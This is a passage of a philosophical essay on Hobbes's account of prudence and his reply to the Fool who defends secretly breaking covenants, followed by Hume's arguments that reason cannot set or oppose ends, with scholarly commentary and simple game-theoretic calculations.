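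Hobbes thinks some people are cleverer than others because their passions differ, above all their desire for power, which for him includes riches, knowledge and honour. In the chapter's best-known sentence, he says that thoughts are to desires "as Scouts, and Spies, to range abroad", finding the way to the things desired. A man who cares little for power in any of these forms may be good, in the sense that he gives no offence, but Hobbes thinks he cannot have a great imagination or much judgement.

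Hobbes compares thoughts to scouts and spies to explain what makes minds quick and steady. Readers often take the comparison as an early version of Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions, but Hobbes's point is narrower, since he does not say here whether reason could find fault with a desire. Scouts can also bring back news that changes a commander's plans, which fits his account of deliberation, where foresight raises new appetites and aversions. In the same passage, he makes intelligence depend partly on what a person wants, since weak desires produce a dull mind. He therefore did not regard ability and desire as fully independent, though this does not tie intelligence to goodness, because power is useful for good and bad ends alike.

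Hobbes also calls passions madness when they are stronger than people ordinarily have. His standard here is mostly what is usual, so this is only weak evidence that he thought reason could condemn a passion for its object.

The chapter also contains a remnant of Aristotle's distinction between wisdom and villainy. Hobbes writes that adding unjust or dishonest means to prudence produces "that Crooked Wisdome" called craft. He thus distinguishes craft from prudence by the means used, as Aquinas did when he discussed craftiness, rather than by the end pursued, as Aristotle did. He has no special name for prudence that serves a worthless end by honest means. Because Hobbes treats dishonesty as an addition to prudence, his crafty man is still fully prudent, whereas Aristotle's villain lacks practical wisdom.

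Hobbes's word "crooked" is still a criticism, and he explains it by calling craft a sign of pusillanimity. In chapter 6 he had defined pusillanimity as wanting things that help our ends only a little and fearing things that hinder them only a little. The crafty man, usually driven by fear or want, takes small advantages that a more confident man would despise. In chapter 10 Hobbes also calls craft dishonourable, though he says that a great and difficult action brings honour whether or not it is just. So at least part of his complaint is that craft shows weakness. He also describes "shifting", such as robbing one man to pay another, as a shorter-sighted craft, and this is plainly a fault in choosing means.

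The word "unjust" implies a moral standard, but for Hobbes that standard depends on agreements and on a government that can enforce them. Where there is no government, he says, nothing is unjust, and force and fraud are the cardinal virtues. He keeps little of Aristotle's distinction except the disapproving name, and even the disapproval depends partly on whether people live in a state.

### Two kinds of Hobbesian prudence

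Hobbes usually used "prudence" to mean skill in prediction. Philosophers today often use the word for rational self-interest and attribute that to Hobbes under the same name. In *Hobbes's Struggle with Contractual Obligation*, for example, Kiesselbach describes one of Hobbes's theories of why people must keep contracts as self-preservation combined with instrumental reason, "i.e. prudence". This is a reasonable description of the theory, but the self-interested rationality that people call Hobbesian comes from Hobbes's account of reason and of the laws of nature rather than his account of prudence.

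Hobbes begins with life without government, in which people compete and distrust each other until everyone is at war with everyone. He defines a law of nature as a rule, "found out by reason", that forbids a man to do what destroys his life or takes away the means of preserving it. From this he derives rules to seek peace where there is hope of getting it, to give up as much liberty as others are willing to give up, and to keep agreements. These rules are conclusions of reasoning in words, so no animal could reach them, however prudent.

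The contrast is not perfectly sharp, because Hobbes sometimes used "prudence" in something like the modern sense. Abizadeh (2018), in *Hobbes and the Two Faces of Ethics*, points out that Hobbes accused people who neglect their own lasting good of sins of imprudence in *De Cive*, and defined prudence as foresight of the path to felicity in a manuscript against the philosopher Thomas White. Even his remark about year-old animals concerns both how much they observe and how well they pursue their good. In *Leviathan*, prudence still mainly means predictive skill, and in either sense of the word, reason rather than prudence discovers the laws of nature.

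### Was Hobbes an instrumentalist?

Scholars disagree about why anyone should obey Hobbes's laws of nature. Rutherford's *Hobbes on Moral Virtue and the Laws of Nature* describes two leading answers, that God commands them and that they tell people how to preserve themselves. Most scholars, including David Gauthier (1969) and Jean Hampton (1986), prefer the second. Pineda's *The Interpretation of Gauthier of Hobbesian Political Argument* (2015) explains that Gauthier saw the war of all against all as a conflict between rational people, each trying to stay safe and become better off.

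Gauthier and Hampton are usually taken to read Hobbes as an instrumentalist. On this view, the laws of nature apply to everyone because everyone wants things that require staying alive. As David Boonin argued, death prevents any future satisfaction of desire. The interpretation fits Hobbes's definitions of reason and good and requires no special faculty for recognizing correct ends.

Abizadeh objects that survival is not a means to everything people want. A martyr wants to die for a cause, some people will accept execution to get revenge, and a son may prefer death to obeying his sovereign's order to kill his parent. Hobbes discussed such people but did not exempt them from the laws of nature. Lloyd (2009), in *The Unity of Practical Wisdom*, also stresses that Hobbes's people care about religious duty, honour and those they love, sometimes against their own narrow interests. These concerns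 make it harder to derive the laws from an overriding desire to survive, but they do not by themselves refute the instrumentalist reading, because unselfish ends need means too.

Abizadeh's second objection concerns time. He imagines an unfit man who wants to be fit, knows that he always will want this and that exercise would help, but has no desire to exercise. Fitness will benefit him only in the future. An instrumentalist who says that he has a reason to exercise because exercise is good for him must assume that he has a reason to care about his future good, whether or not he cares about it now. In that case his good over time, rather than his present desire, explains the reason. Abizadeh calls this view prudentialism and attributes it to Hobbes.

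An instrumentalist need not accept the first step. She can say that the man should exercise because he wants to be fit, and treat this requirement as basic. The objection works better if the man doesn't care about his future fitness. Instrumentalism then gives him no reason to exercise for the sake of that fitness, but Hobbes seems to think he has one. In *De Cive* Hobbes writes of an "irrationall appetite" that leads people to prefer a present good to a future one, and Abizadeh infers that, for Hobbes, a good counts equally whenever it comes.

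The instrumentalist has an answer to this too. Hobbes says in chapter 11 that everyone's voluntary actions aim both to get a contented life and to secure it. If we all want future contentment, a man who neglects it defeats one of his own desires. But this answer works less well for the martyr, who may want other things more.

Another objection is that Hobbes never states the principle that Abizadeh attributes to him. Michael LeBuffe argued in an online discussion of the book that Hobbes would have announced anything so fundamental. Abizadeh replies in *On Arash Abizadeh* that Hobbes did announce it, in his definition of a law of nature, which forbids self-destruction without mentioning what anyone wants. Abizadeh adds that Hobbes meant by self-preservation keeping a life worth living, with its contentments, and the Latin version of *Leviathan* refers more generally to harm to oneself. This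 is good evidence, but another phrase Abizadeh favours, that reason "dictateth to every man his own good", comes from Hobbes's report of an opponent, the Fool, who thinks that breaking agreements can be reasonable. Hobbes does not challenge the phrase there, but he does not assert it in his own voice either.

Gert (2001), in *Hobbes on reason*, argued against most commentators that Hobbes thought natural reason has its own end, a person's preservation. A remark on revenge in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* supports this reading. Hobbes says that glorying in hurting someone, with no future good in view, is contrary to reason. He also objects that pointless cruelty tends to start wars, but he presents this effect as a further reason against it.

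A course page on Hobbes from Pomona College raises the further question of whether means-end reasoning could "dictate" anything. Knowing that keeping agreements leads to peace is knowing a fact about causes, which is different from being required to act on it. Hobbes says that the laws of nature are properly only "conclusions or theorems" unless we consider them as God's commands. Rutherford takes this seriously and thinks the laws influence people by affecting their desires or becoming settled habits of character, and that reason does not command appetite directly. If he is right, Hobbes may not have held that practical reason requires us even to take suitable means to our ends.

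Hobbes clearly accepted the separability claim, since he thought prudence could serve any design and that a crafty man still had it. He also came close to the motivation claim by making the will an appetite, though he left open whether thought alone can produce one. The ends claim fits his remarks about good in chapter 6 but conflicts with his laws of nature, if these forbid even a willing martyr to destroy himself. The means-only claim would then conflict with them too, because it implies the ends claim. Abizadeh and Gert seem to have the better argument about how Hobbes defines those laws, but he so often assumes that people want to preserve themselves that he may never have considered whether the laws bind people who do not. On his account, reason determines very little about what people should want beyond self-preservation and the peace it requires.

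## Hobbes's Fool and the case for profitable injustice

Hobbes held that it is rational to seek peace and to keep the agreements that peace depends on. But someone who breaks an agreement in secret might enjoy both the peace and the profit. Hobbes addresses this problem in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, by arguing with a character he calls the Fool. Their dispute raises the question of whether intelligence alone would lead a self-interested person to act justly. If it would, the separability claim could still be true, but it would matter less, because skilful people with selfish ends would mostly behave like good people.

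Hobbes uses "justice" to mean keeping valid covenants. A covenant is an agreement in which at least one party does his part later, so the other has to trust him.

### The Fool's argument

Hobbes borrows the Fool from Psalm 14, where the fool says in his heart that there is no God. Hobbes's Fool agrees, and adds that there is no such thing as justice. He admits that people make covenants and that "injustice" is the usual name for breaking them, but he doubts that injustice is always unreasonable.

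1. Each person is responsible for his own preservation and contentment.
2. The most reasonable actions are those that best serve the agent's ends.
3. Breaking a covenant sometimes serves a person's ends better than keeping it.
4. So it is sometimes reasonable to break a covenant.

The Fool's favourite case is seizing a kingdom. An heir who kills his father for the throne may gain enough power to ignore both what other people say about him and what they can do to him. Hobbes complains that through this kind of reasoning "Succesfull wickednesse hath obtained the Name of Vertue". He doesn't mention Machiavelli, but the complaint would fit what Machiavelli wrote about Agathocles.

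Hobbes seems to accept premise 2, as Corsa (2011) points out in *Thomas Hobbes' Response to the Fool*, though he could have rejected it by saying that reason sometimes requires people to act against their own interests. He asks whether keeping the covenant is "against reason, that is, against the benefit" of the person who has to keep it. He therefore has to attack premise 3 by showing that nobody can reasonably expect to gain from breaking a covenant.

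### Hobbes's two replies

Hobbes limits his dispute with the Fool to cases where the other party has already performed, or where some power will make him perform. If two people exchange promises where no government can enforce them, and either has reason to fear that the other will not perform, he thinks the promises do not bind. *The Invisible Foole* (Vanderschraaf 2009) explains the problem with a later example from Hume's *Treatise*. Two farmers have corn that will ripen on different days, and each needs the other's help. Once the first has helped with the second's harvest, the second has all the benefit he was going to get, and returning the favour will take him a day's work.

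Hobbes's first reply is that we should judge an action by what the agent could foresee. If breaking a covenant was likely to destroy him, he acted unreasonably even if some accident made it profitable. This is right, and it answers many of the Fool's historical examples. A usurper's peaceful death in bed is little evidence that his plan was a good one. But Hobbes's reply does not show that breaches are always bad bets.

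The second reply is meant to show this. In a state of war nobody can survive by his own strength or wit, so everyone needs confederates. A man who breaks his covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him, and no group will knowingly admit or keep such a man. If he does live in a group, it is because of other people's errors, which he "could not foresee, nor reckon upon". If the group throws him out, he dies.

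Hobbes applies both replies to rebellion. A rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and if he does, he teaches others to take the throne from him in the same way. The second point is a good one, but it gives the rebel a reason to be careful after he wins, and Machiavelli had already described how a careful usurper might last.

The weak point in Hobbes's argument is the word "declareth", since a man who breaks a covenant secretly declares nothing. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* says the argument depends on the mistaken assumption that anyone who breaks a covenant reveals it.

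### How small a risk is small enough

Suppose a merchant has received goods on credit and could falsify the accounts to pay less than he owes. Compared with paying honestly, he gains 10 if nobody finds out, but loses 200 if somebody does, because other merchants stop dealing with him. Let *p* be the chance of detection. On average, cheating brings him 10(1 − *p*) − 200*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is below 10/210, or about 4.8%.

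In general, a breach is profitable if the chance of detection is below *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain if it goes undetected and *L* is the loss if it is detected. Raising the loss to 2,000 lowers the threshold to about 0.5%, and raising it to 20,000 lowers it to about 0.05%. No finite loss brings the threshold to zero. An infinite loss would, but a merchant who treated ruin as infinitely bad could not send out a ship either, since every voyage carries some risk of ruin.

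The American philosopher Gregory Kavka raised this objection in 1983, and Robson (2015), in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*, quotes it as the most compelling. Kavka argued that right reason will favour the breach if the chance of discovery and punishment is small enough and the prospective gain large enough. The size of the gain matters as much as the risk. If being caught meant a loss of 200, a gain of 1,000 would make the breach worthwhile even with an 80% chance of detection. This is why a kingdom is such a good example for the Fool.

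A government does not remove the difficulty. Hobbes says that the sovereign must threaten a punishment greater than the benefit people expect from breaking their agreements. That would be enough if the sovereign caught everyone who cheated. But suppose that, compared with keeping his agreement, the merchant gains 10 if he cheats undetected and loses only slightly more than 10 if he is caught. He then does better on average by cheating, unless the chance of detection is nearly one half or higher.

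Stephen Darwall has tried to defend Hobbes by arguing that people in the state of nature cannot assign probabilities to such risks. That would make them cautious, but it is not obvious that keeping a covenant is the cautious choice, since doing so among armed strangers can also be dangerous. And outside the state of nature, a merchant in a settled town may have a good idea of how often anyone checks the books.

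### Open and silent Fools

Kinch Hoekstra proposed that Hobbes was arguing only against a Fool who openly says he will break covenants when it suits him, or who breaks them so blatantly that he might as well have said so. On this reading, Hobbes's reply succeeds, because nobody wants such a person as an ally and he would be foolish to count on people making an exception for him. The reading also explains Hobbes's use of the word "declareth". Peter Hayes objected that "the only fool worth arguing against is the silent one."

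Hayes seems right about the philosophical question, whatever Hobbes intended. The Fool speaks "in his heart" and only sometimes with his tongue, so Hobbes had at least noticed the Fool who keeps his view to himself. Kiesselbach adds that in the Latin *Leviathan* of 1668, Hobbes removed the words about declaring. Hoekstra considers this a slight modification of a modest thesis, while Kiesselbach thinks Hobbes knew his argument failed against a covenant-breaker nobody could identify and had no better argument. The deletion hints at such a private doubt but is weak evidence for it.

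Another way to answer the silent Fool is to appeal to his character. Corsa, building on David Boonin-Vail, argues that confederates reject a covenant-breaker because of the disposition his actions reveal. In *De Cive* Hobbes compares a troublesome man to a stone so rough and angular that a builder throws it away, and in *Leviathan* he adds that the stone is too hard to smooth. One lapse might therefore be forgivable, but someone who cheats whenever it benefits him forms a habit that others will eventually notice.

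This argument is better than the one about declaring, because habits are harder to hide than single acts. But it still depends on the factual claim that habits show, and some people hide theirs for a lifetime. Robson also points out that the argument only works for a Fool who expects to live long enough for his habits to matter. Someone who expects to live three more months, and can keep a secret that long, has little reason to worry about what his habits will reveal.

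### A community that remembers

Vanderschraaf restates Hobbes's reply using game theory. Two people have a covenant, and each can perform or not. If both perform, each gets 1, and if neither does, each gets 0. If only one performs, the one who cheats gets more than 1 and the other suffers a loss. In a single exchange, cheating is better whatever the other person does.

The result can change if the exchanges continue and everyone performs only with people who have never cheated a partner who performed. The cheat then makes his extra profit once and gets nothing afterwards, while an honest person gets 1 each time. If the profit from cheating once equals that of five honest exchanges, honesty is more profitable for anyone who expects more than five exchanges. This is a natural way to understand Hobbes's warning that a covenant-breaker will find himself without confederates, though Hobbes had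 no such model.

Hobbes's reply to the Fool works only if people expect to go on dealing with one another, punish cheats, and know who the cheats are. Vanderschraaf notes that Hobbes gives no argument that people will behave this way. In a community where everyone else keeps their agreements no matter what others do, the Fool does best by cheating them all.

Knowledge is the most fragile of these conditions. Gaylord and D'Andria built a computer model in which people met, traded and exchanged lists of known cheats, and those who refused to deal with cheats did better than the cheats. But everyone in the model told the truth. When Vanderschraaf allowed cheats to put their victims on the lists, the cheats came out ahead, because honest people began to punish the innocent. Credit bureaus and similar institutions can help, as long as most of the reports they receive are accurate.

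Cooperation can also fail because people know too much. Kavka and the philosopher Brian Skyrms considered people who all know that nobody will have more than a million exchanges. In the last possible exchange there is no future cooperation to protect, so both parties cheat. Because they know this, they have no reason to cooperate in the one before it either, and so on back to the first. The argument requires everyone to know the limit, and to know that everyone else knows it and is rational, so it probably describes few real communities. But it means that making people more rational and better informed would not necessarily make them more cooperative.

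Finally, Vanderschraaf gives the Fool the ring from Plato's *Republic*, which made a shepherd invisible and helped him murder a king. This Fool can cheat under someone else's name and disappear. He may still have a reason not to cheat, because each victim might stop trusting everybody, and the distrust might spread until there was nobody left to cheat. Vanderschraaf proves that honesty can be the better policy if people react this harshly, but admits that the Fool has no particular reason to expect them to. Vanderschraaf judges both Hobbes's reply and his own to be inconclusive.

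### Rules and dispositions

Other philosophers have tried to apply the calculation to policies instead of single acts. As Kiesselbach explains, Kavka thought that Hobbes's people choose rules of conduct and do not trust ordinary calculations of interest where disaster is possible. People often overestimate their chances of escaping detection, so a simple rule of keeping covenants may serve them better than judging each case.

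The Fool can ask why he should not adopt a rule with an exception for very large and very safe gains. The best answer is that he would misjudge which gains those were. This is good advice for most people, but someone who estimated risks more accurately would have less reason to follow a rule without the exception, so the argument gets weaker as the agent gets more intelligent.

Gauthier made a bolder attempt in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which Zenzinger's *The Resurgence of the Foole* examines closely. Gauthier distinguishes two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever best serves his interests at each choice. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people he expects to cooperate, even when he could gain by betraying them, and treats everyone else as a straightforward maximiser would. Gauthier insists that a constrained maximiser "reasons in a different way" and is not merely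 a far-sighted egoist protecting his reputation.

Suppose first that people can see each other's dispositions. Constrained maximisers then make agreements with one another and refuse to deal with straightforward maximisers, who never get the chance to betray anyone. A self-interested person choosing between the two dispositions would choose constraint.

In practice, people can judge each other's dispositions only imperfectly. Suppose that a kept agreement is worth 10 to each party, that betrayal is worth 15 to the betrayer, and that having no agreement is worth nothing. If honest people always recognise one another but detect a disguised cheat less than a third of the time, the cheat does better on average than they do. Gauthier's argument therefore still faces the problem of detection, though what must be detected is now a person's character rather than an act.

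Edward McClennen and Duncan MacIntosh raised a different objection. The constrained maximiser adopted his disposition because it served his interests, but once the other party has performed, dropping it would serve them better. It is unclear why, by the same standard, he should not drop it. Gauthier can answer that the maximiser chose the disposition permanently. MacIntosh replies that if the maximiser cannot drop it, he no longer chooses to cooperate. Zenzinger adds that a permanent disposition is also a disadvantage, since it would prevent a person from responding to changed circumstances.

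MacIntosh's own solution is for people to come to prefer justice for its own sake. They would then want to keep faith and would need no constraint. Zenzinger doubts that this is secure, because people who can change their preferences once can change them back. Even if the change lasted, a person would agree with Hobbes only because he had gained a final end that the Fool lacks.

Lovett (2019), in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*, thinks Hobbes was attempting something similar. He reads the reply as an incomplete argument that it can be prudent to prevent oneself from being fully prudent later. This makes good sense if the binding is external. A man who hands his money to a trustee, or helps to set up a sovereign, changes what he will be able to do or the consequences of doing it. A private resolution changes neither, so the objection from McClennen and MacIntosh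 applies to it again. External binding restrains a silent Fool only to the extent that somebody is watching him.

### Guilt and the sensible knave

Robson adds that cheating harms the cheat even if nobody finds out. The first breach may cause severe guilt, and later ones add to it. If he becomes numb to guilt, he will probably cheat more often and so be more likely to get caught. He will also learn how easy it is to deceive people, and may start to suspect that his friends are deceiving him.

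The merchant can easily include guilt in his calculation. If the guilt is as bad for him as a loss of 12, it outweighs a gain of 10 even when he runs no risk. The argument about numbness is weaker. If each breach carries a 2% chance of detection, and detection loses him 200 and ends his career as a cheat, then a plan of fifty breaches gives him about a 64% chance of being caught but still leaves him about 184 ahead on average. Frequent cheating becomes a bad policy only if it makes him careless or makes others watchful.

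Robson concedes that the guilt argument applies to many Fools but not all. He replies that people can't know beforehand how cheating will affect them, so a rational person would take the danger seriously. But someone who has cheated before and felt no guilt has some evidence of how cheating will affect them.

Hume discussed a person of this kind in 1751, in the *Conclusion* of his second *Enquiry* (Hume Texts Online). He argues that virtue generally agrees with self-interest but allows a possible exception for justice. A "sensible knave" accepts that society needs rules of property and that honesty is the best policy in general, but thinks that a particular dishonest act could enrich him "without causing any considerable breach in the social union and confederacy". So he keeps the rule and takes advantage of every exception. This avoids the threat of spreading distrust that Vanderschraaf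 describes, provided that the knave is right about how little harm he does.

Hume admits that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be "a little difficult" to find one that convinces him. If his heart does not rebel against treachery, he has lost a considerable motive to virtue, and we should expect him to act accordingly. But Hume also argues that knaves who intend to cheat moderately and secretly are tempted to go too far, and lose their reputation for good. Even successful knaves, he adds, give up peace of mind and a good opinion of themselves for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

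The warning about temptation is sensible, but it applies to knaves with poor self-control. The point about peace of mind depends on what a person cares about, as Hume acknowledges when he writes that an honest man who feels its importance will cherish it. Earlier in the section, he remarks that people fail in their duty to society because they do not feel generous, not because they would not wish to be. An argument might persuade the knave that he would be happier with a different character without giving him that character.

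Hobbes also describes a man whom the Fool could not tempt. In chapter 15, he says that actions are truly just when they come from a rare "Gallantnesse of courage" that makes a man scorn to owe his contentment to fraud. An unjust man may do the same things out of fear, but he remains unjust because his will follows the apparent benefit. Kiesselbach thinks Hobbes was not entitled to this distinction because he had based justice on self-interest. Whether or not Kiesselbach is right, the distinction limits what a successful reply to the Fool could achieve, since the reply would give a selfish man a reason to act justly without making him less selfish.

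### What prudence needs

Some scholars doubt that Hobbes meant to rest justice on advantage alone. Mark Peacock argues that Hobbes kept obligation and advantage separate as concepts but thought they coincided in fact. On that reading, a man who profits from secretly breaking a covenant still violates an obligation, but the Fool can grant this and ask why he should care. *Reason and Justice* (2024) traces Hobbes's vagueness to an unresolved tension between what John Rawls called the "rational", the effective pursuit of one's own ends, and the "reasonable", a willingness to live with others on fair terms. This diagnosis seems fair, because Hobbes needs the Fool to be reasonable but argues with him only about what is rational.

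On the Fool's own terms, prudence (the intelligent pursuit of one's own interests) supports just conduct when a person has something to lose that others can take away. Whether he does depends partly on his ends. The argument works for someone who wants a long and comfortable life among others, but much less well for a dying man or a fanatic.

Hobbes's answer to the Fool also depends on people being roughly equal in power. His second reply assumes that nobody can defend himself alone, and elsewhere in the chapter he remarks that people who think themselves wise hardly ever beat the rest by force. If nature has made people unequal, he says, they must still treat each other as equals, because those who think themselves equal will not make peace on any other terms. This argument gives a strong man a reason to treat people fairly only if they can hold out against him.

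Even among equals, a person has reason to be just only if there is a real risk of detection and enough other people keep their covenants. Hobbes accepts that a man who kept all his promises where nobody else did would only "make himselfe a prey to others". Intelligence helps a person see when these conditions hold. It may also help him hide what he does and manage with fewer allies, so a cleverer Fool could have less reason to be just than a stupid one.

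## Hume's arguments that reason cannot set ends

Hobbes answered the Fool by appealing to the Fool's own interests. Ralph Cudworth (1617–1688) and Samuel Clarke (1675–1729), two English clergymen who wrote against Hobbes, held instead that some actions are wrong in themselves. Clarke added that anyone who understands this will act on it unless something has corrupted his will. If Clarke is right, people who reason well enough will tend to give up bad ends, whatever they stand to gain from them. The Scottish philosopher David Hume attacked this view in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Its first two books, on the understanding and the passions, came out in 1739, and the third, on morals, in 1740.

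### Morality as eternal truth

Cudworth's *A Treatise concerning Eternal and Immutable Morality*, published in 1731, long after his death, replies both to Hobbes and to theologians who thought that God's will makes things right or wrong. Cudworth argues that things are what they are by nature, not by anyone's will. Not even God could make a body triangular without giving it three angles equal to two right angles, and likewise no command can make an action just unless it has the nature of justice. Cudworth also considers a ruler who makes a law that people must obey him. The law is pointless if they already had a duty to obey, and if they had none, it cannot give them one, because they have no duty to obey this law either.

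This is a good argument against anyone who derives all duties from commands. But Hobbes also relied on laws of nature that reason discovers before there is any sovereign, and he could say that people should obey because the alternative is war. In Proposition I of his discourse on natural religion, Clarke tried to turn this answer against him. He argued that if mutual destruction is so bad that people had good reason to make agreements to prevent it, then destroying one another was already unreasonable before they made any. Hobbes could accept that too, since such a war endangers everyone in it, so Clarke needs a theory of his own to show that people have reasons beyond self-interest.

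The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Clarke* (2003) names only Shaftesbury as Clarke's rival in the British ethics of his generation. Hume used Clarke's vocabulary to describe the side he opposed. According to Clarke, the relations between things make some ways of acting fit and others unfit, as plainly as one number is larger than another. It is fitter to save an innocent man when I can than to let him die, even if I never promised him anything. Someone who denies this is like a geometer who insists that a crooked line is straight. Clarke also thinks that understanding these fitnesses directs the will of every intelligent being not corrupted by private interest or passion. People are still free to act badly, because we can fail to do what we know is right, even though we cannot help assenting to a proof. On this account, the burglar has either misunderstood what she is doing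 or let a passion overrule her knowledge.

Clarke is therefore a moral rationalist, who thinks that reason alone can discover moral requirements and give anyone who understands them a reason to comply. Cudworth is harder to classify. In the last chapter of his treatise, he agrees with Hobbes that no rule of good and evil comes from objects considered in themselves. He looks for the rule in the mind, but says it springs from a "more inward, and vital Principle" than mere ideas, one that inclines intelligent beings to do some things and avoid others. This sounds more like a built-in inclination than the perception of a truth, so Hume's arguments bear more directly on Clarke.

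### Hutcheson's two kinds of reasons

Hume drew on the Irish philosopher Francis Hutcheson, who distinguished two meanings of "a reason for acting" in *Illustrations on the Moral Sense*, the second part of *An Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections* (1728). An exciting reason is a truth that moves someone to act, as the truth that wealth buys pleasures moves a lover of luxury to pursue wealth. A justifying reason is a truth that leads us to approve of an action, such as the truth that fighting in a just war protects one's countrymen. Hutcheson argues that exciting reasons presuppose desires or affections, and that justifying reasons presuppose a moral sense, a natural capacity to feel approval of kind affections and the actions that flow from them.

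Hutcheson argues about exciting reasons by asking for the reason behind each reason. A man wants wealth because it brings pleasure and ease, but if we ask why he wants pleasure, he has no further truth to offer. He has an instinct to pursue his own happiness, but he is moved by the instinct and not by the truth that he has it, just as rhubarb strengthens the stomach and the proposition "rhubarb strengthens the stomach" does not. Similarly, a benevolent man has no further truth to offer for wanting mankind to be happy. Someone might suggest the truth that the happiness of a hundred people is a greater quantity than the happiness of one. Hutcheson replies that if we had no concern for other people, this truth would no more move us than learning that a hundred stones are more than one would move a man with no desire for heaps to pile them up.

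A rationalist could answer that explanations also end somewhere in geometry, and nobody concludes that reason cannot grasp the axioms. The claim that the public good is worth pursuing may be a moral axiom. Hutcheson's example of the stones is his better argument, because it shows how someone could accept a clear truth and not care about it. But that truth is about quantities, and Clarke would say that truths about fitness are different.

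Tilley (2012), in *Exciting Reasons and Moral Rationalism in Hutcheson's Illustrations upon the Moral Sense*, argues that this passage mainly answered Gilbert Burnet, a follower of Clarke who had criticised Hutcheson in the *London Journal* in 1725, and was not part of Hutcheson's case against moral rationalism. In that case, Hutcheson argued that the rationalists' claims about conformity to truth or reason are either false or tacitly rely on a moral sense. There are as many truths about robbery, for instance, as about respect for property, so conformity to truth cannot be what makes an action right. Hume, by contrast, used a claim about motives as a premise in an argument about morals.

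### How reasoning serves a desire

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the second book of the *Treatise*, Hume gives three distinct arguments that reason alone never moves the will and never opposes a passion. His "passions" include desires as well as emotions. He is opposing the common view that reason and passion struggle against each other and that a good person lets reason win.

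Hume's first argument examines each kind of reasoning. Demonstration compares ideas, as in mathematics, and does not move anyone by itself. A merchant adds up his account with someone to learn what sum will pay the debt, so arithmetic affects his conduct only by informing his judgement about causes and effects. Reasoning about causes and effects depends on experience and serves a desire that is already there. When we expect pleasure or pain from something, we feel drawn to it or averse to it, and the feeling spreads to whatever we think will cause or prevent that thing. If we cared about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that they were connected would not concern us.

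This supports the motivation claim, that no belief or reasoning moves anyone without some desire. But Clarke would object that Hume's list leaves out the perception of moral fitness, the very point in dispute. Another difficulty is that the prospect of pleasure, where Hume's account starts, looks like a belief. Millican, in *Hume*, stresses that Hume did not think beliefs were powerless. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, Hume says that belief gives an idea an influence on the passions like that of an actual impression. In the third book he allows that reason can excite a passion by telling us that a suitable object exists, as when someone learns that there is a bakery round the corner and may start to want a bun.

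Hume's defender will say that the news moves only someone who already likes buns, which seems right. The claim is then that a belief can move us only if we are already susceptible to it. But Clarke could accept this and say that rational beings are susceptible to moral truth simply because they are rational.

Hume answers Clarke in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the opening section of Book 3 of the *Treatise*. He says that it is one thing to know virtue and another "to conform the will to it". Any connection between the two would be causal, and we can learn of causal connections only from experience. Clarke has to claim that this connection holds in every well-disposed mind, however much the minds differ in other ways, and no experience of human beings could establish that. This is the closest Hume comes to a claim about minds in general, and Bostrom later cited his view of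 motivation in support of the orthogonality thesis. But Hume argues here only that nobody can prove Clarke's claim, which is weaker than saying that every combination of intelligence and aims is possible.

The same principle limits Hume's own argument. As Millican points out, if we learn about causes only from experience, then nobody can show by abstract reasoning that a belief could never cause an action. Hume's claim about motivation therefore has to be a generalisation about people. Cases like the merchant's can support this generalisation but cannot prove it.

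### Whether reason can resist a passion

The second argument in Hume's section builds on the first.

1. Only a contrary impulse can hold back the impulse of a passion.
2. If reason could supply such an impulse, that impulse could have produced an act of will on its own.
3. Reason alone cannot produce an act of will.
4. So reason cannot hold back a passion.

Reason therefore cannot be what resists a passion. Hume then writes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". This sums up his argument about which parts of the mind can oppose each other, though out of context it sounds like advice to give in to one's urges. The words "ought only to be" are harder to explain, since it is odd to recommend what could not be otherwise. Hume probably means that we should not expect reason to have a kind of control it cannot have.

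Step 2 is doubtful because a power to hinder need not include a power to produce. Friction, for example, can stop a cart but cannot set one moving. Hume himself says that he may long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, but that his longing ceases when someone convinces him of his mistake. In the same way, the burglar stays at home once she learns that the silver is only plate, so reason has prevented an act of will without producing an opposing impulse.

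Hume can say that no struggle took place. The burglar wanted to get into the house because she wanted money, and she lost the desire to get in when she saw that it would not get her any, though she still wanted money as much as before. This is a fair description, and it defends his claim that reason and passion do not fight, but not his broader claim that reason cannot prevent volition.

Even if this argument succeeds, it concerns only what reason has the power to do. Reason might be unable to stop the burglar from wanting her idle life but still able to show that she is wrong to want it, so the claim about ends needs a different argument.

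### Passions and truth

Hume's third argument is that passions cannot conflict with truth or reason because they do not represent anything. He calls a passion "an original existence", meaning that it is not a copy of anything else. When he is angry, he says, his anger no more refers to another object than his being thirsty, or sick, or more than five feet tall. Only something that represents the world can conflict with the truth, by representing the world wrongly.

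Hume then allows that a passion can be called unreasonable in two cases. It may rest on a false belief that something exists, as when the burglar fears a dog that died last year. Or someone acting on a passion may misjudge causes and effects and so choose means that will not achieve the end. Even in these cases, Hume adds, the judgement is unreasonable, strictly speaking, and not the passion.

In his most notorious examples, Hume says that he would not offend against reason by preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger", by choosing his own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness, or by preferring what he admits is his lesser good to his greater. The second example is absurdly unselfish, so he is not excusing selfishness, as the first alone might suggest. He does not say that any of these preferences is sane or decent, only that none of them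 need involve a false judgement, which on his account is the only thing that could make them contrary to reason.

Hume's third example conflicts with Hobbes's view, at least on Abizadeh's reading, in which reason requires us to weigh present and future goods equally. For Hume, concern for one's own lasting good is one desire among others, and a person who lacks it has not reasoned badly. Neither Machiavelli nor Hobbes stated so plainly that reason cannot set ends.

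The premise that passions represent nothing is hard to believe. If I am angry with my brother for losing my keys, my anger is about my brother and the keys, whereas my height is not about anything. But the argument may not need this premise. Millican explains that philosophers now put the point in terms of "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to match the world, and it is false if it doesn't. A desire is supposed to get the world to match it. If the burglar wants the silver and does not have it, her desire is unsatisfied but not false. A desire can therefore represent something without being true or false.

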